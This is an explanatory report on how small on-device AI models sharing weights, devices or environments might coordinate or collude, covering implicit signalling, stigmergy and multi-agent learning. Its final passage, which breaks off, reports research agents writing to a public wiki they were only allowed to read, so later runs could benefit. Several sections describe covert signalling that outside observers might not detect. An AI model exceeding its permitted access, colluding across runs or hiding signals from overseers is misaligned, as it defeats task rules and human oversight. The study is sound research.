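# Coordination and collusion among many small AI models on shared devices

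## What do models on shared devices have in common, and what counts as coordination?

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on the user's own hardware instead of in a data centre. Phones, laptops, cars, household appliances and some medical devices now have them. The ones on phones are mostly small language models, which can summarise a message, answer a question or operate an app. They work without a network connection, keep the user's data on the device, and save the app's developer server costs.

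A few companies supply the software for most phones, so a few models account for a very large number of copies. A fleet is all the deployed copies and variants that can affect one another or draw on the same resource. Researchers in several fields have begun to ask whether the members of a fleet could come to act together in ways that nobody designed and that testing any single copy would not reveal. Answering that requires knowing what these models share and defining "coordination", which people use to mean several different things.

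### What runs on phones and laptops in late 2026

On Android, Google's mobile operating system, the main on-device model is Gemini Nano, and the apps that use it share one copy per phone. Google's guide for app developers, *Gemini Nano*, describes a system service called AICore that downloads the model, keeps it up to date and runs it for apps. An app that needs a summary sends its text to AICore, which screens the input for safety, runs the model, screens the output and returns it. Saving storage is a major reason for sharing. *Gemini Nano on device*, a talk by two Google employees (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026), puts the models now shipping at roughly 3 to 4 gigabytes, which is a lot for every app to include separately.

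Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026, according to McCullough (2026) in *Gemma 4*. That figure covers all versions up to then and counts devices that can run the model, whether or not their owners use it. Gemini Nano 4, the newest version, has since shipped on Samsung's folding phones, unveiled on 22 July (Imtiaz and Montemayor, 2026, *Optimize your apps for the next generation of Samsung Galaxy devices*), and on Google's Pixel 11 series in August. By the end of August, Google's documentation listed seven Nano 4 phones, which Li (2026) names in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*. None of these announcements gives the number of Nano 4 devices in use.

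Older versions remain in service beside it. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists phones and tablets from thirteen brands, some running the second version of Nano and some the third. Google's Chrome browser adds more copies on desktop computers. It tests the machine's graphics processor and downloads either a variant with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) or a lighter one with about 2 billion. The Android and Chrome fleet therefore consists of several large families of nearly identical copies, so calling it "millions of copies of one model" is a slight simplification.

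Apple's current models reached the public with iOS 27 in the week of 18 September 2026. *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* (Christoffel, 2026) covered the release. Apple describes a family of five models, three for servers and two for devices. The smaller device model, AFM 3 Core, is dense, which means it uses all of its 3 billion parameters for every request. The larger one, AFM 3 Core Advanced, is sparse and activates only 1 to 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time. All of its weights are stored in the phone's flash storage. When a request arrives, a small block of the network processes it, selects a set of "experts" (groups of weights suited to that kind of request) and loads them into working memory alongside other weights that always stay active. Two phones with identical files can therefore be using different weights at a given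 moment, though similar requests should lead to similar selections.

The larger model needs 12 gigabytes of memory, which most iPhones lack, according to TechSpot's *iOS 27's most advanced on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM* (2026). Apple's announcement doesn't give the number of devices for either model. Apple built the five models in collaboration with Google, which is relevant to how similar models are across brands. All five started from a common foundation before Apple specialised each one. The announcement doesn't specify whether any weights or training data came from Gemini.

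### Adapters, tools and the cloud

Companies usually train one general base model and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the base for one task or app, instead of training a separate model for each task. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Each layer of a network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the layer computes (*W* + *BA*)*x*. If *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* and *A* together hold 32,768, less than one per cent as many.

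Chrome's proofreading feature uses a LoRA adapter on a shared base model, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), and AICore holds LoRA weights for Android. Two apps with different adapters on the same base are likely to inherit many of the same tendencies and weaknesses, even if they look like separate products. Updates keep the models alike because Chrome checks for a new base model whenever the browser starts and for new adapters every day. It downloads a new base in full and switches to it without interruption. A change in behaviour that Google introduces, on purpose or by accident, can spread across desktop Chrome about as fast as people restart their browsers.

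Tool calling lets a language model act, rather than only produce output for someone to read. The developer supplies a list of functions, such as one that sets an alarm and one that reads the calendar. The model replies with a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which may then call another function. Engineers call a model an agent when it works towards a goal through this loop.

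Phones gained much of this during 2026. Google's developer kit for Gemini Nano now includes a component that runs the loop automatically, and Nano 4 powers task automation on Samsung's folding phones (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini Nano 4 is finally here with Samsung's latest foldables*). Smart-home controls on the Pixel 10 work offline using a related open model (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*). In May Google previewed AppFunctions, an experimental interface through which an app can offer its own tools and data to agents on the phone (Shi, 2026, *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences from Google I/O*). In November it extended Gemini Intelligence, its set of agent features, to more phones, including the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27 (Thirumalai, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence*). These features give agents more ways to affect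 one another. For example, an agent with tools can change a calendar entry or a thermostat setting that another agent will later read.

Much of what a phone appears to do still happens on remote servers. Android developers can choose hybrid inference, which routes each request to either the local model or a larger one in the cloud. Shi lists four settings: prefer the device, prefer the cloud, device only and cloud only. Apple assigns its most demanding work, including complex reasoning and agentic tool use, to a server model. An "on-device agent" may therefore do its simple steps locally and its planning in a data centre. Apple designed its servers never to store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple, so moving work to a server does not by itself let anyone monitor the whole fleet of devices.

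### From one phone to millions

What agents have in common depends on how far apart they are. Apps or agents on one phone share a lot, including the physical copy of the model. Devices in one home, hospital ward or road junction may come from different makers and run unrelated models, but they act on the same surroundings. Copies of one model across the world have the same weights, but most will never interact.

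| What agents share | On one phone | In one home, ward or junction | Across the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One copy of the base, sometimes with different adapters | Often different models from different makers | A few versions of the same model |
| Files and notifications | Many, within the user's permissions | Some, through a home hub or hospital system | Mostly public web pages and online accounts |
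| Scarce resources | Battery, processor time, the user's attention | Circuit capacity, radio spectrum, road space, nurses' time | Power grids, servers, markets |
| Training updates | Ready-made updates from the vendor | Separate updates from each vendor | The vendor's updates, and joint training where a vendor uses it |
| Direct messages | Where apps or the system allow them | Over a local network, if the makers support it | Through an online service |

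The phone is the most closely regulated of these settings, at least on Android. AICore isolates each request and keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing them, so one app cannot leave information in the shared model for another. AICore also cannot access the internet directly. Google limits how often an app can call the model through its developer interface and allows calls only while the app is in the foreground, so the agents of two ordinary apps will usually take turns. These rules prevent agents from communicating through the model itself, but not through the calendar, photo folder or notification tray. An app can also send the model's answers anywhere its own permissions allow.

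Nobody enforces comparable rules in a house or at a junction. A heat pump, a car charger and a battery on the same circuit are linked by its wiring, but they may have three manufacturers, none of which tested its product with the other two.

Worldwide, the strongest link between models is their common origin. Copies could also influence each other through federated learning, in which many devices compute updates to one shared model while their raw data stays local. Apple says it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions, which rules out one version of this. Chrome's documentation describes traffic only from Google to the browser. For these large language models, then, the updates that the two companies document go from the vendor to devices, not from one phone to another.

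### Coordination, correlated behaviour and collusion

In a hypothetical street of 100 houses, each house has a battery that can charge at 5 kilowatts and a small model that decides when to charge it. The transformer that feeds the street can carry 300 kilowatts of charging. All 100 batteries run the same model and use the same electricity tariff, which gets cheaper at midnight. They all start charging then, and the load jumps to 500 kilowatts. This is correlated behaviour, in which agents act alike because they are alike or receive the same input, without responding to one another.

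Suppose each model can now read the voltage at its own socket. Heavy charging on the street lowers the voltage, and the models have learned to wait when it drops. Up to 60 batteries charge while the rest wait, and as the early ones fill up, the others begin. The batteries have never exchanged a message, but what each one does now depends on what its neighbours are doing. This is coordination, which means dependence between agents' actions that arises because they respond to one another, directly or through something they share. The voltage is an implicit channel, which is a channel that carries information through ordinary actions or their side effects. Biologists and roboticists use the term stigmergy for cases where agents respond to traces that others have left in the environment.

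Suppose finally that the batteries can sell power back in the evening, in a local market where the price rises as supply shrinks. Competition ought to push each battery to sell whenever the price covers its costs. The models might instead learn to hold power back as long as the others do, and to flood the market for a few evenings after any battery stops holding back. The price would stay high, so battery owners would profit and neighbours without batteries would pay more. This is collusion, meaning coordination that benefits the agents or their principals (the people or firms they act for) at the expense of someone they should serve or compete with. Collusion could also harm the owners. If the manufacturer earned a commission on every sale, models trained to maximise that commission might learn to pass power back and forth between houses all evening, wearing out the owners' batteries.

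Correlated behaviour and coordination can produce identical records, so it helps to have a test that separates them. Write *A* and *B* for what two batteries do, and *X* for the things they have in common, such as the tariff and the weights. In the midnight case *A* and *B* match, but the match disappears as a source of information once *X* is known:

P(*A*, *B* | *X*) = P(*A* | *X*) × P(*B* | *X*)

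A more practical check is to force one battery to stay idle and see whether the other behaves differently. In the notation of causal inference, P(*B* | do(*A* = idle)) equals P(*B*) if the behaviour is merely correlated, and differs from it if *B* responds to *A*. On the street, an engineer could switch off half the batteries for a night. If their behaviour is merely correlated, the other 50 start at midnight as before. If they respond to one another, batteries that would have waited now start at once, because 50 of them draw only 250 kilowatts and the voltage stays high enough.

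Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) similarly note in a footnote to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two systems' decisions can become correlated through explicit communication or through a common cause or process. A test for how decisions became correlated can't establish collusion by itself, because someone must also judge who gained, who lost, and how the agents ought to have behaved.

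Correlation can also become coordination over time. If the electricity company notices the midnight peak and moves the cheap hour to one o'clock, all 100 batteries move with it the next night. Each battery is then responding, through the tariff, to what the whole street did the night before. This counts as coordination under the definition above, which requires neither skill nor benefit, even though the only result is a later peak.

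Per-model evaluation tests a model without the other agents it will meet in use. A battery from this street could do well in such a test, since it charges when power is cheap and saves its owner money. Apple's published results for its 2026 models come from per-model tests. Human graders compared single responses and preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model's on 45.6 per cent of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3 per cent. Other tests covered speech, dictation and attempts to provoke harmful output. The announcement does not describe any test in which two agents shared a task or a resource. Per-model tests are a reasonable way to find out whether an assistant writes good summaries, but they do not examine how groups of agents behave.

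### Where the question comes from

Economists studied collusion long before AI models existed, and research on groups of artificial agents is decades old. In the 2020s, general-purpose models became easy to copy and able to act. Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than forty researchers writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, brought these lines of research together in February 2025. They objected that AI systems "are developed and tested in isolation" although they will soon interact, and they proposed a classification of what could go wrong.

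The classification depends first on whether people want the agents to cooperate, and then on how far the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective, as when two batteries in a house with one owner start together and trip the main breaker. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives overlap only in part. It includes any outcome in such a setting that could be improved for one party without making another worse off, so households that cause a blackout on their street by all drawing power at the midnight price are in conflict, even without a dispute between them. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. This is looser than the definition above because it does not require the agents or their principals to gain. Hammond and colleagues also doubt that intent, which many accounts of human collusion rely on,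 means much for simple pricing or trading programs.

One of their experiments shows how specialising a shared model can lead to coordination failures. They fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model that runs in a data centre, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. In simulated traffic, the two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised models. The experiment was designed to create this clash, so the failure rate doesn't show how often real cars would block an ambulance. But each specialised model was following the rule it had been taught, and the failures came from putting them on the same road. Adapters on a shared base could create the same sort of mismatch.

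Alongside the three failures, the report lists seven risk factors, which are conditions that make failure more likely whatever the agents are trying to do. They are information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Some apply to fleets of devices more than others. Network effects include the risk that many similar agents fail in the same way at once. Destabilising dynamics include feedback loops, such as a peak in demand that moves each time devices shift their use to the cheapest hour. Multi-agent security includes attacks that spread from one agent to the next.

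Emergent agency is the most speculative of the seven. Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour that a group shows but none of its members shows alone, and they exclude mere accumulation. A group that pursued a goal none of its members had would qualify, but the midnight peak would not, because it is one battery's behaviour multiplied by a hundred. Their report's section on emergent agency is the only one without a case study, because in early 2025 they knew of no example among advanced agents.

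They were mainly concerned with powerful, autonomous agents, where they expected the effects to be most severe. But they noted in a footnote that software is easy to duplicate and that developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of instances, which also applies to models on phones and home batteries. On-device models already exist in such numbers, though each is less capable, and on Android an ordinary app loses access to Gemini Nano when the user switches away from it.

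## How can agents coordinate without sending messages?

The batteries that measured their street's voltage coordinated by reacting to how much power the neighbours drew. An implicit channel can also carry a fact that only one agent knows, if a partner can observe what that agent does and work out what the choice depended on.

Suppose a house has a car charger and a heat pump, each controlled by a small model. The charger's model can read the owner's calendar, which shows whether she will get up at five or at seven. The two times are equally likely. The heat pump's model must choose one of them to warm the house, and it can't read the calendar, but it can read the electricity meter. The car needs an hour of charging, and electricity costs the same at one o'clock as at two, so either hour is equally good. If the charger's model picks the hour at random, the heat pump's model is right half the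 time. If both models follow the rule "one o'clock means five, two o'clock means seven", the heat pump's model can use the meter reading to choose correctly every time.

The charger has passed on one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. With *k* equally good actions, a single choice can carry at most log₂(*k*) bits. Four equally cheap hours could carry two bits, enough to distinguish four getting-up times. In the notation of information theory, if *X* is the private fact and *A* is the action,

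I(*X*; *A*) ≤ H(*A*) ≤ log₂(*k*)

The information an action reveals about the fact, I(*X*; *A*), can't exceed the uncertainty about the action itself, H(*A*), which is greatest when all *k* actions are equally likely. A real channel will usually carry less than this maximum. For instance, if someone runs the tumble dryer at one o'clock, the heat pump may misclassify it as the car.

Signalling can also cost money. Suppose warming the house at the right time is worth 40 pence a night to the owner. Guessing the time is then worth 20 pence a night on average, and knowing it is worth 40. If signalling adds *c* pence to each night's bill, it is worthwhile only when *c* is below 20. In general, a signal is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds its cost. Here the same owner bears the cost and gets the benefit, but if the charger and the heating had different owners, the charger's model might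 have no reason to help.

The opposite rule, in which one o'clock means seven, works equally well. But if the charger follows one rule and the heat pump follows the other, the house is warm at the wrong time every night, which is worse than guessing. With *k* facts and *k* actions there are *k*! (*k* factorial) such rules, or 24 for four actions and 40,320 for eight. If two agents each pick a rule at random, the receiver interprets a signal correctly with probability 1/*k*, the same as for a blind guess. So on average, a channel doesn't help agents that have no way of arriving at the same rule.

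### When a signal counts as communication

Most research on how agents arrive at such rules comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The usual model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, and agent *i* receives only a partial observation *oᵢ* of it. Each agent chooses an action on the basis of its own history of observations. The joint action *u* then moves the environment to a new state *s′* with probability T(*s′* | *s*, *u*), and the whole team receives a single reward R(*s*, *u*). The agents try to maximise the expected sum of these rewards,

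E[Σₜ γᵗ R(*sₜ*, *uₜ*)]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the house, the getting-up time is part of the state, only the charger observes it, and the reward is the value of the warmth minus the electricity bill. If the model includes no message channel, whatever passes between the agents has to travel through their actions and the effects of those actions.

Communication requires positive signalling and positive listening, two terms from *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019). Positive signalling means that an agent's message depends statistically on what the agent has observed or is about to do. Positive listening means that the partner would behave differently if only the message were different. The paper defines both for explicit messages, but an action can take the message's place. The charger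 meets the first condition if the hour it chooses depends on the calendar. The heat pump meets the second if it would have chosen another time had the car charged at the other hour.

Researchers can easily find that an agent's messages predict its actions and wrongly infer that they influence its partner. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small simulated agents on one-round games in which the agents' interests partly conflicted, the payoffs changed every round and each agent could send a message before acting. A score for how well an agent's message predicted its own next action averaged 0.202 in the smallest games. The researchers then trained agents whose messages were replaced with random ones before the partner saw them, so what an agent sent could have no effect, and the score was still 0.198. In the ordinary setup, changing the message left the partner's choice practically unchanged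 in 89 per cent of the smallest games and in almost all of the largest.

The apparent signals were a by-product of the agents' design. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so the two were related. When Lowe and colleagues gave the agents separate networks for acting and messaging, the score fell to 0.028. Mistaking a by-product for a signal may be even easier with implicit channels, because ordinary actions depend on private information for reasons unrelated to signaling. A charger that reads the calendar will charge earlier before an early start to have the car ready, whether or not another device is monitoring the meter.

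A measure can also fail to detect that an agent is using the messages it receives. Lowe and colleagues describe an agent that always announces its next action truthfully to a partner that always makes the best reply. The payoffs change, so the best reply to a given announcement is sometimes one action and sometimes the other. Averaged over many rounds, the partner's actions appear unrelated to the announcements, even though the partner relied on every one.

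### What agents trained together have learned

In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (2020), Tian, Zou and colleagues paid agents directly for being informative. Each agent has a belief network, which estimates the partner's hidden information from the partner's past actions, and a policy network, which chooses what to do. In training, an agent earns a bonus when its action brings the partner's estimate closer to the truth than it has been so far:

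*r* = *r*ₑ + α[KL(*x* ‖ *b*\*) − KL(*x* ‖ *b*′)]

Here *r*ₑ is the ordinary reward, *x* is the agent's private information, *b*\* is the partner's best estimate so far, and *b*′ is its estimate after the new action. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far an estimate is from the truth, and α sets the weight of the bonus. The researchers then retrain the belief network on the agents' new behaviour and repeat.

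Tian and colleagues mainly tested their method on a simplified form of bidding in the card game bridge. Two partners hold 13 cards each and can describe them only through their bids, while the opponents always pass. Each bid also commits the pair to a target, so a bid made to share information can leave them with a worse one. The researchers scored the agents on 30,000 unseen deals and averaged the results over six training runs. Their method beat an agent that ignored its partner, a version without the bonus and a version that trained the belief network only once. The bids had acquired meanings. In one deal, a bid of one club raised the partner's estimate of the bidder's strength in clubs.

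The bridge partners shared one belief network and one policy network. Another experiment, Silent Guide, partly relaxed this by giving two agents separate belief networks that learned from different data. The agents moved among three landmarks, and only the Guide knew which one the Listener should reach. With the bonus, the Guide learned to stand at the goal, and the Listener learned to follow. Without it, the Listener learned to ignore the Guide and wait in the middle. But the agents still learned in the same simulated world for the same reward, and walking to the goal is about the least arbitrary signal they could have found. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether agents with separate networks could settle on a code like the charger's.

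Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, trained three simulated pursuers to catch an evader on a plane whose edges wrap around. Each pursuer learned with its own network and could see where everyone was. It received 50 points for a capture and lost a tenth of a point for every step without one, with no bonus for sharing information. The pursuers started out faster than the evader, and the researchers gradually slowed them down. The trained pursuers still caught the evader when they moved at half its speed. Three comparison teams all failed once their speed fell to 80 per cent of the evader's. One team ran straight at the evader, one used a hand-written encircling strategy, and one learned in the same way as the successful team but its members couldn't see one another.

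The most useful comparison is with the team whose members couldn't see one another. They learned fixed roles, such as always approaching from the left, which were too rigid to catch a much faster evader. This suggests the successful pursuers used one another's positions. Grupen and colleagues also measured how strongly one pursuer's move predicted another's next move, and found up to 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the comparison teams.

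That figure needs some caution, because the measure also rose at low speeds for pursuers that ran straight at the evader and ignored their teammates. Grupen and colleagues call this effect "phantom coordination". Those pursuers influenced one another only indirectly, when the evader dodged one and the others turned to follow it. The failure of the team whose members could not see one another is better evidence of signalling than the number of bits.

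In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave agents a rule for reading each other's actions as messages. Their Implicit Channel Protocol uses actions that mainly gather information and otherwise change little, and every agent gets the same table matching those actions to messages. The agents only have to learn what to send and how to use what they receive. In one version, the table is random and fixed from the start. In another, the agents first practise with a real message channel, and the researchers then translate its messages into actions.

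One of their games shows how much a shared table can help. Three agents each have a digit that the other two can see. On its turn, an agent either guesses its own digit or reveals whether one segment of another agent's digit, drawn as on a pocket calculator, is lit. A correct guess earns 10 points and a hint loses 0.1, so a hint is worth giving if it raises the chance of a correct guess by more than one percentage point. Taken literally, a hint reveals at most one bit. But an agent has 14 hints to choose from, so its choice could convey log₂(14), or about 3.8 bits, which is more than the 3.3 or so needed to identify a digit. Agents with a random table finished in 8.63 turns on average, compared with about 12.4 for agents trained without one by a standard team-learning method. Three of those turns are guesses, which leaves roughly 5.6 hints instead of 9.4.

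An agent can even tell several partners different things with a single action. If it sees a 7 and a 5, it can signal the last digit of their sum, 2. The agent holding the 7 can see the 5, so it subtracts 5 from 2 and gets −3, which becomes 7 if the count wraps around at ten. The agent holding the 5 does the same with the 7. Wang and colleagues used this method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give hints only about colours and numbers. Over several runs, their four-player team's best result was 24.91 out of 25, against a best of 23.81 for the strongest earlier learning method they compared it with. In a third game, in which four agents look for hidden goals on a grid, the random table gave 2.17 times the baseline score.

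These results show how much a code helps agents that already have one, but not how likely agents are to invent one. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) points out that the protocol also assumes every agent sees every other agent's actions perfectly and at once, which robots often can't do. Household devices would have the same difficulty, since a heat pump reading a meter sees only one total for the whole house. The survey *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that implicit signalling often performs worse than explicit messages, because the receiver has to tell signals from ordinary behaviour and the sender has to make one action serve two purposes.

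Theoretical work has since clarified how much information such channels can carry. *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems* (2025) applies the theory of channel capacity to controllers that slightly change their control inputs to send messages to a receiver observing the system. Chen and Gündüz mainly want to help developers mark and trace their own models, but their *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* (2026) proves that an agent sharing a source of randomness with an observer can convey a message without changing how often it takes each action in each situation, so an outsider who counts the agent's actions might find nothing unusual.

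### Training together and training apart

The agents in all three studies learned together for a shared reward. Even Grupen and colleagues' pursuers, which had separate networks, practised as a team for thousands of rounds. Most on-device models have had no such practice. Their vendors train them in data centres to predict text, follow instructions and use tools, then freeze their weights and ship them. This training doesn't reward a model for helping another phone's model guess a hidden fact.

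Freezing the weights is the less important difference. Researchers in this field normally train a team, stop training and then test it, so the agents that caught the evader and won at Hanabi also had frozen weights. Freezing preserves any code a model learned in training but prevents it from learning a new one through further training. A language model that keeps a record of past events might still pick up a partner's habits from that record.

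Training agents separately matters far more, and much of the evidence comes from Hanabi. Agents usually learn the game through self-play, practising with copies of themselves or with fixed partners, and they often develop private rules. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play its leftmost card. Such rules earn the team excellent scores, but *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls them "arbitrary handshakes" that fail when an agent meets a partner from another training run.

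The standard check is cross-play, which pairs agents that learned by the same method in separate runs and compares their scores with those they get alongside their usual partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses this check. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reproduces the problem in a tiny version of Hanabi, with 30 runs of the same training procedure that differed only in their random starting point. Self-play could settle on either of two conventions, and players that had learned different ones failed when paired, like the charger and the heat pump with opposite rules.

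Devices from different manufacturers therefore seem unlikely to develop a shared code spontaneously, at least one that uses arbitrary signals. If two runs of the same program can't interpret each other's signals, there is little reason to expect that a charger and a heat pump could, when their makers used different data, methods and goals.

### Could identical weights supply the code?

Two phones with the same version of Gemini Nano are a different case, because they carry copies of a single training run. In Hanabi terms they resemble an agent playing with its own copy, the situation in which private rules work best. A receiver with the sender's weights also has, in effect, a complete description of how the sender behaves. It could ask what it would have done itself in each possible situation and reason backwards with Bayes' rule:

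P(*x* | *a*) ∝ P(*x*) × P(*a* | *x*)

P(*x*) is the prior probability of the private fact *x*, and P(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* given *x*. If the model tends to charge at one o'clock when the calendar shows an early start, a copy of it could infer the early start from the meter. The copies would not need to agree on a rule in advance, since both devices already have the same rule in the model they run.

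The argument is sound if both conditions for communication are met. The team's reward made the Hanabi agents' signals informative. A general language model's choice between two equally cheap hours may not depend on the calendar at all, in which case its copy has nothing to decode. If the choice does depend on the calendar by accident, the copy still has to check the meter, recognise the car and have some use for the answer. The devices may also have different adapters, instructions or recent histories, which change P(*a* | *x*), and a receiver that doesn't know the sender's instructions will reconstruct the wrong behaviour.

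Experiments with language models support parts of the argument. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models, the smallest with half a billion parameters, to pick the same option from a list as an unseen partner. They scored agreement on a scale where picking at random gives about 1. On one set of questions, people told to coordinate scored 1.85, a group of Llama models 2.24 and a group of Qwen models 1.92. Groups of models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups.

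Much of that agreement required no attempt to coordinate. When the instruction was only to pick an option, people's score fell to 1.12, but the Llama models still scored 2.02 and the Qwen models 1.77. By the definitions used here, this is mostly correlated behaviour, and no model had a private fact to signal. But it does show that similar models have similar defaults, which could be used to build a code. Those defaults can be fragile. After long reasoning, one of the larger models often chose the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled, so two identical copies could choose different options if their apps list them in a different order.

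*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tested signalling between isolated copies of seven models accessed over the internet. One copy knew which of two words was the target and wrote a description of each, and another copy had to identify the target from the descriptions. Many pairs succeeded with no joint training, although most models did much worse when the sender had to avoid hints that a casual reader would notice. Pairs from different model families did worse than identical copies. That comparison was small and used only words on which every model had already succeeded with its own copy, so it probably exaggerates the advantage of identical weights.

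The experiment is directly relevant to the reply based on identical weights, since the sender had private information and the receiver acted on the sender's text. But Shirnin and Kudelya had told both copies that they were playing a signalling game. In a few informal attempts where the receiver wasn't told, they saw no successful coordination. Two home devices running the same model normally wouldn't be told either, and they would have to interpret a meter reading instead of a paragraph of text.

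Agents could coordinate through a shared written convention instead of joint training or identical weights. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents had to write programs that played Hanabi with partners generated independently by other agents. All the agents received the same written Hanabi conventions, and each had to allow for different tactics where the text left a choice open. Devices from rival makers could similarly share a code if their developers gave them the same instructions, even if the developers didn't intend the devices to signal to each other.

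None of these experiments shows frozen models starting to signal through their ordinary actions unprompted. The reinforcement learning results would apply much more directly if a manufacturer trained its charger and heat pump models together in a simulated house and rewarded both for keeping the bill low and the owner warm. Training could then attach meanings to charging times without anyone intending it, and every household that bought the pair would receive models with the same code in their weights.

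## Can agents coordinate through traces they leave in a shared environment?

The charger had to encode the owner's getting-up time in its choice of hour because it had no other way to share it. Suppose both devices now connect to a home hub that stores their schedules and lets them name each one. The charger's model saves a schedule called "Car, finish before 5 a.m. start". That evening, the heat pump's model reads the list and sets the heating so the house is warm by 5 a.m. Although rival companies trained the two models, both can read English, so they need no private code.

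The saved schedule is a trace, and coordination through traces is called stigmergy. One agent's action leaves a lasting change in the environment. Another agent later encounters that change and acts differently because of it, usually leaving a new trace of its own. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites build large nests with nobody in charge. One termite drops a pellet of mud, which makes others more likely to drop theirs nearby, and the growing heap attracts still more.

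Agents can coordinate through a lasting trace, such as a heap of mud or a saved schedule, even if they are never active at the same time. A dip in a street's voltage doesn't allow this, because it lasts only as long as the charging that causes it.

### Robots that build and robots that leave trails

Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal built TERMES, a robotic version of the termites, and described it in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (2014). Small climbing robots carry blocks one at a time onto the structure they are building. Before work starts, a program converts a drawing of the finished structure into one-way routes across it and a set of rules that every robot carries. A robot follows a route, compares the height of the stack beneath it with the heights next to it, and puts its block down where the rules allow. Each added block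 changes the heights that the next robot measures, and so changes what that robot does. The rules prevent mistakes that the robots couldn't repair later, such as a step too high to climb. The robots send no messages and don't need information about how many others are working.

Other robots leave marks only to guide each other, as ants do with pheromones. In *Phormica* (2020), Muhammad Salman and colleagues coated a floor with a material that changes colour under ultraviolet light. Each robot could shine this light on the ground behind it and detect coloured trails with its camera. The colour fades once the light is gone, so old trails disappear on their own.

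People wrote the rules in both systems. Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, instead let simulated robots learn what to do with traces. The robots fetched pellets through a narrow tunnel, where they easily blocked one another. Each had its own neural network and saw only its immediate surroundings. As the robots moved, they updated a virtual map showing where they had been, what they were doing and whether they were carrying a pellet, and each robot could read the map for the cells near it. The strength of a mark, ρ, changed at every step according to

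ρ(*t* + 1) = (1 − α)ρ(*t*) + β

where α is the rate of decay and β is the amount that new activity adds. If α is 0.1 and β is 1, a cell in constant use approaches a level of 10. When the traffic stops and β drops to zero, the mark loses a tenth of its strength at each step and halves in about seven. A strong mark therefore means recent traffic.

The table gives the number of pellets each team delivered per episode. The two comparison methods are I-DQN, in which agents learn independently without pheromones, and MAPPO, a widely used method for training teams.

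| Method | 1 robot | 2 robots | 3 robots | 4 robots | 5 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With virtual pheromones | 46 | 87 | 102 | 115 | 114 | 110 |
| I-DQN | 43 | 63 | 99 | 73 | 79 | 35 |
| MAPPO | 43 | 99 | 92 | 57 | 21 | 2 |

"Scaling" here means that the team's output doesn't collapse as the team grows. Eight robots delivered slightly fewer pellets than four. Output per robot fell from 46 to about 14 as the team grew. The robots learned to keep two lanes, one for each direction. In one five-robot test, two stayed out of the tunnel, as some ants do to avoid jams.

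The eight-robot result depended on staged training as well as pheromones. Five-robot teams with pheromones still got stuck until Aina and Ha began training with two robots and added the others one at a time, while the earlier ones stopped learning. None of the four variants they compared in detail used staged training without pheromones, so it's hard to say how much the pheromones contributed in the larger teams. All the robots were of one kind and read the map without error. Real robots would need physical markers or a server to maintain the map.

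### How OpenAI's agents came to share a wiki

In June 2026, language-model agents used traces in a place that nobody had prepared for them. OpenAI was running the agents in its data centres on timed research questions. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and had to find a number on a public statistics website. After answering, it waited, typically for ten to ninety minutes, and then received a variation of the question. This happened five or six times. In one task the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and much less for the later ones, so it helped to know the later questions in advance. After the last round the sandbox was deleted, along with everything the agent had learned.

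Many runs received the same task at about the same time, but some were further along than others. A run on its fourth question had information that would help a run still on its second. The agents were allowed to read the internet but not write to it, yet they found a way to write on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

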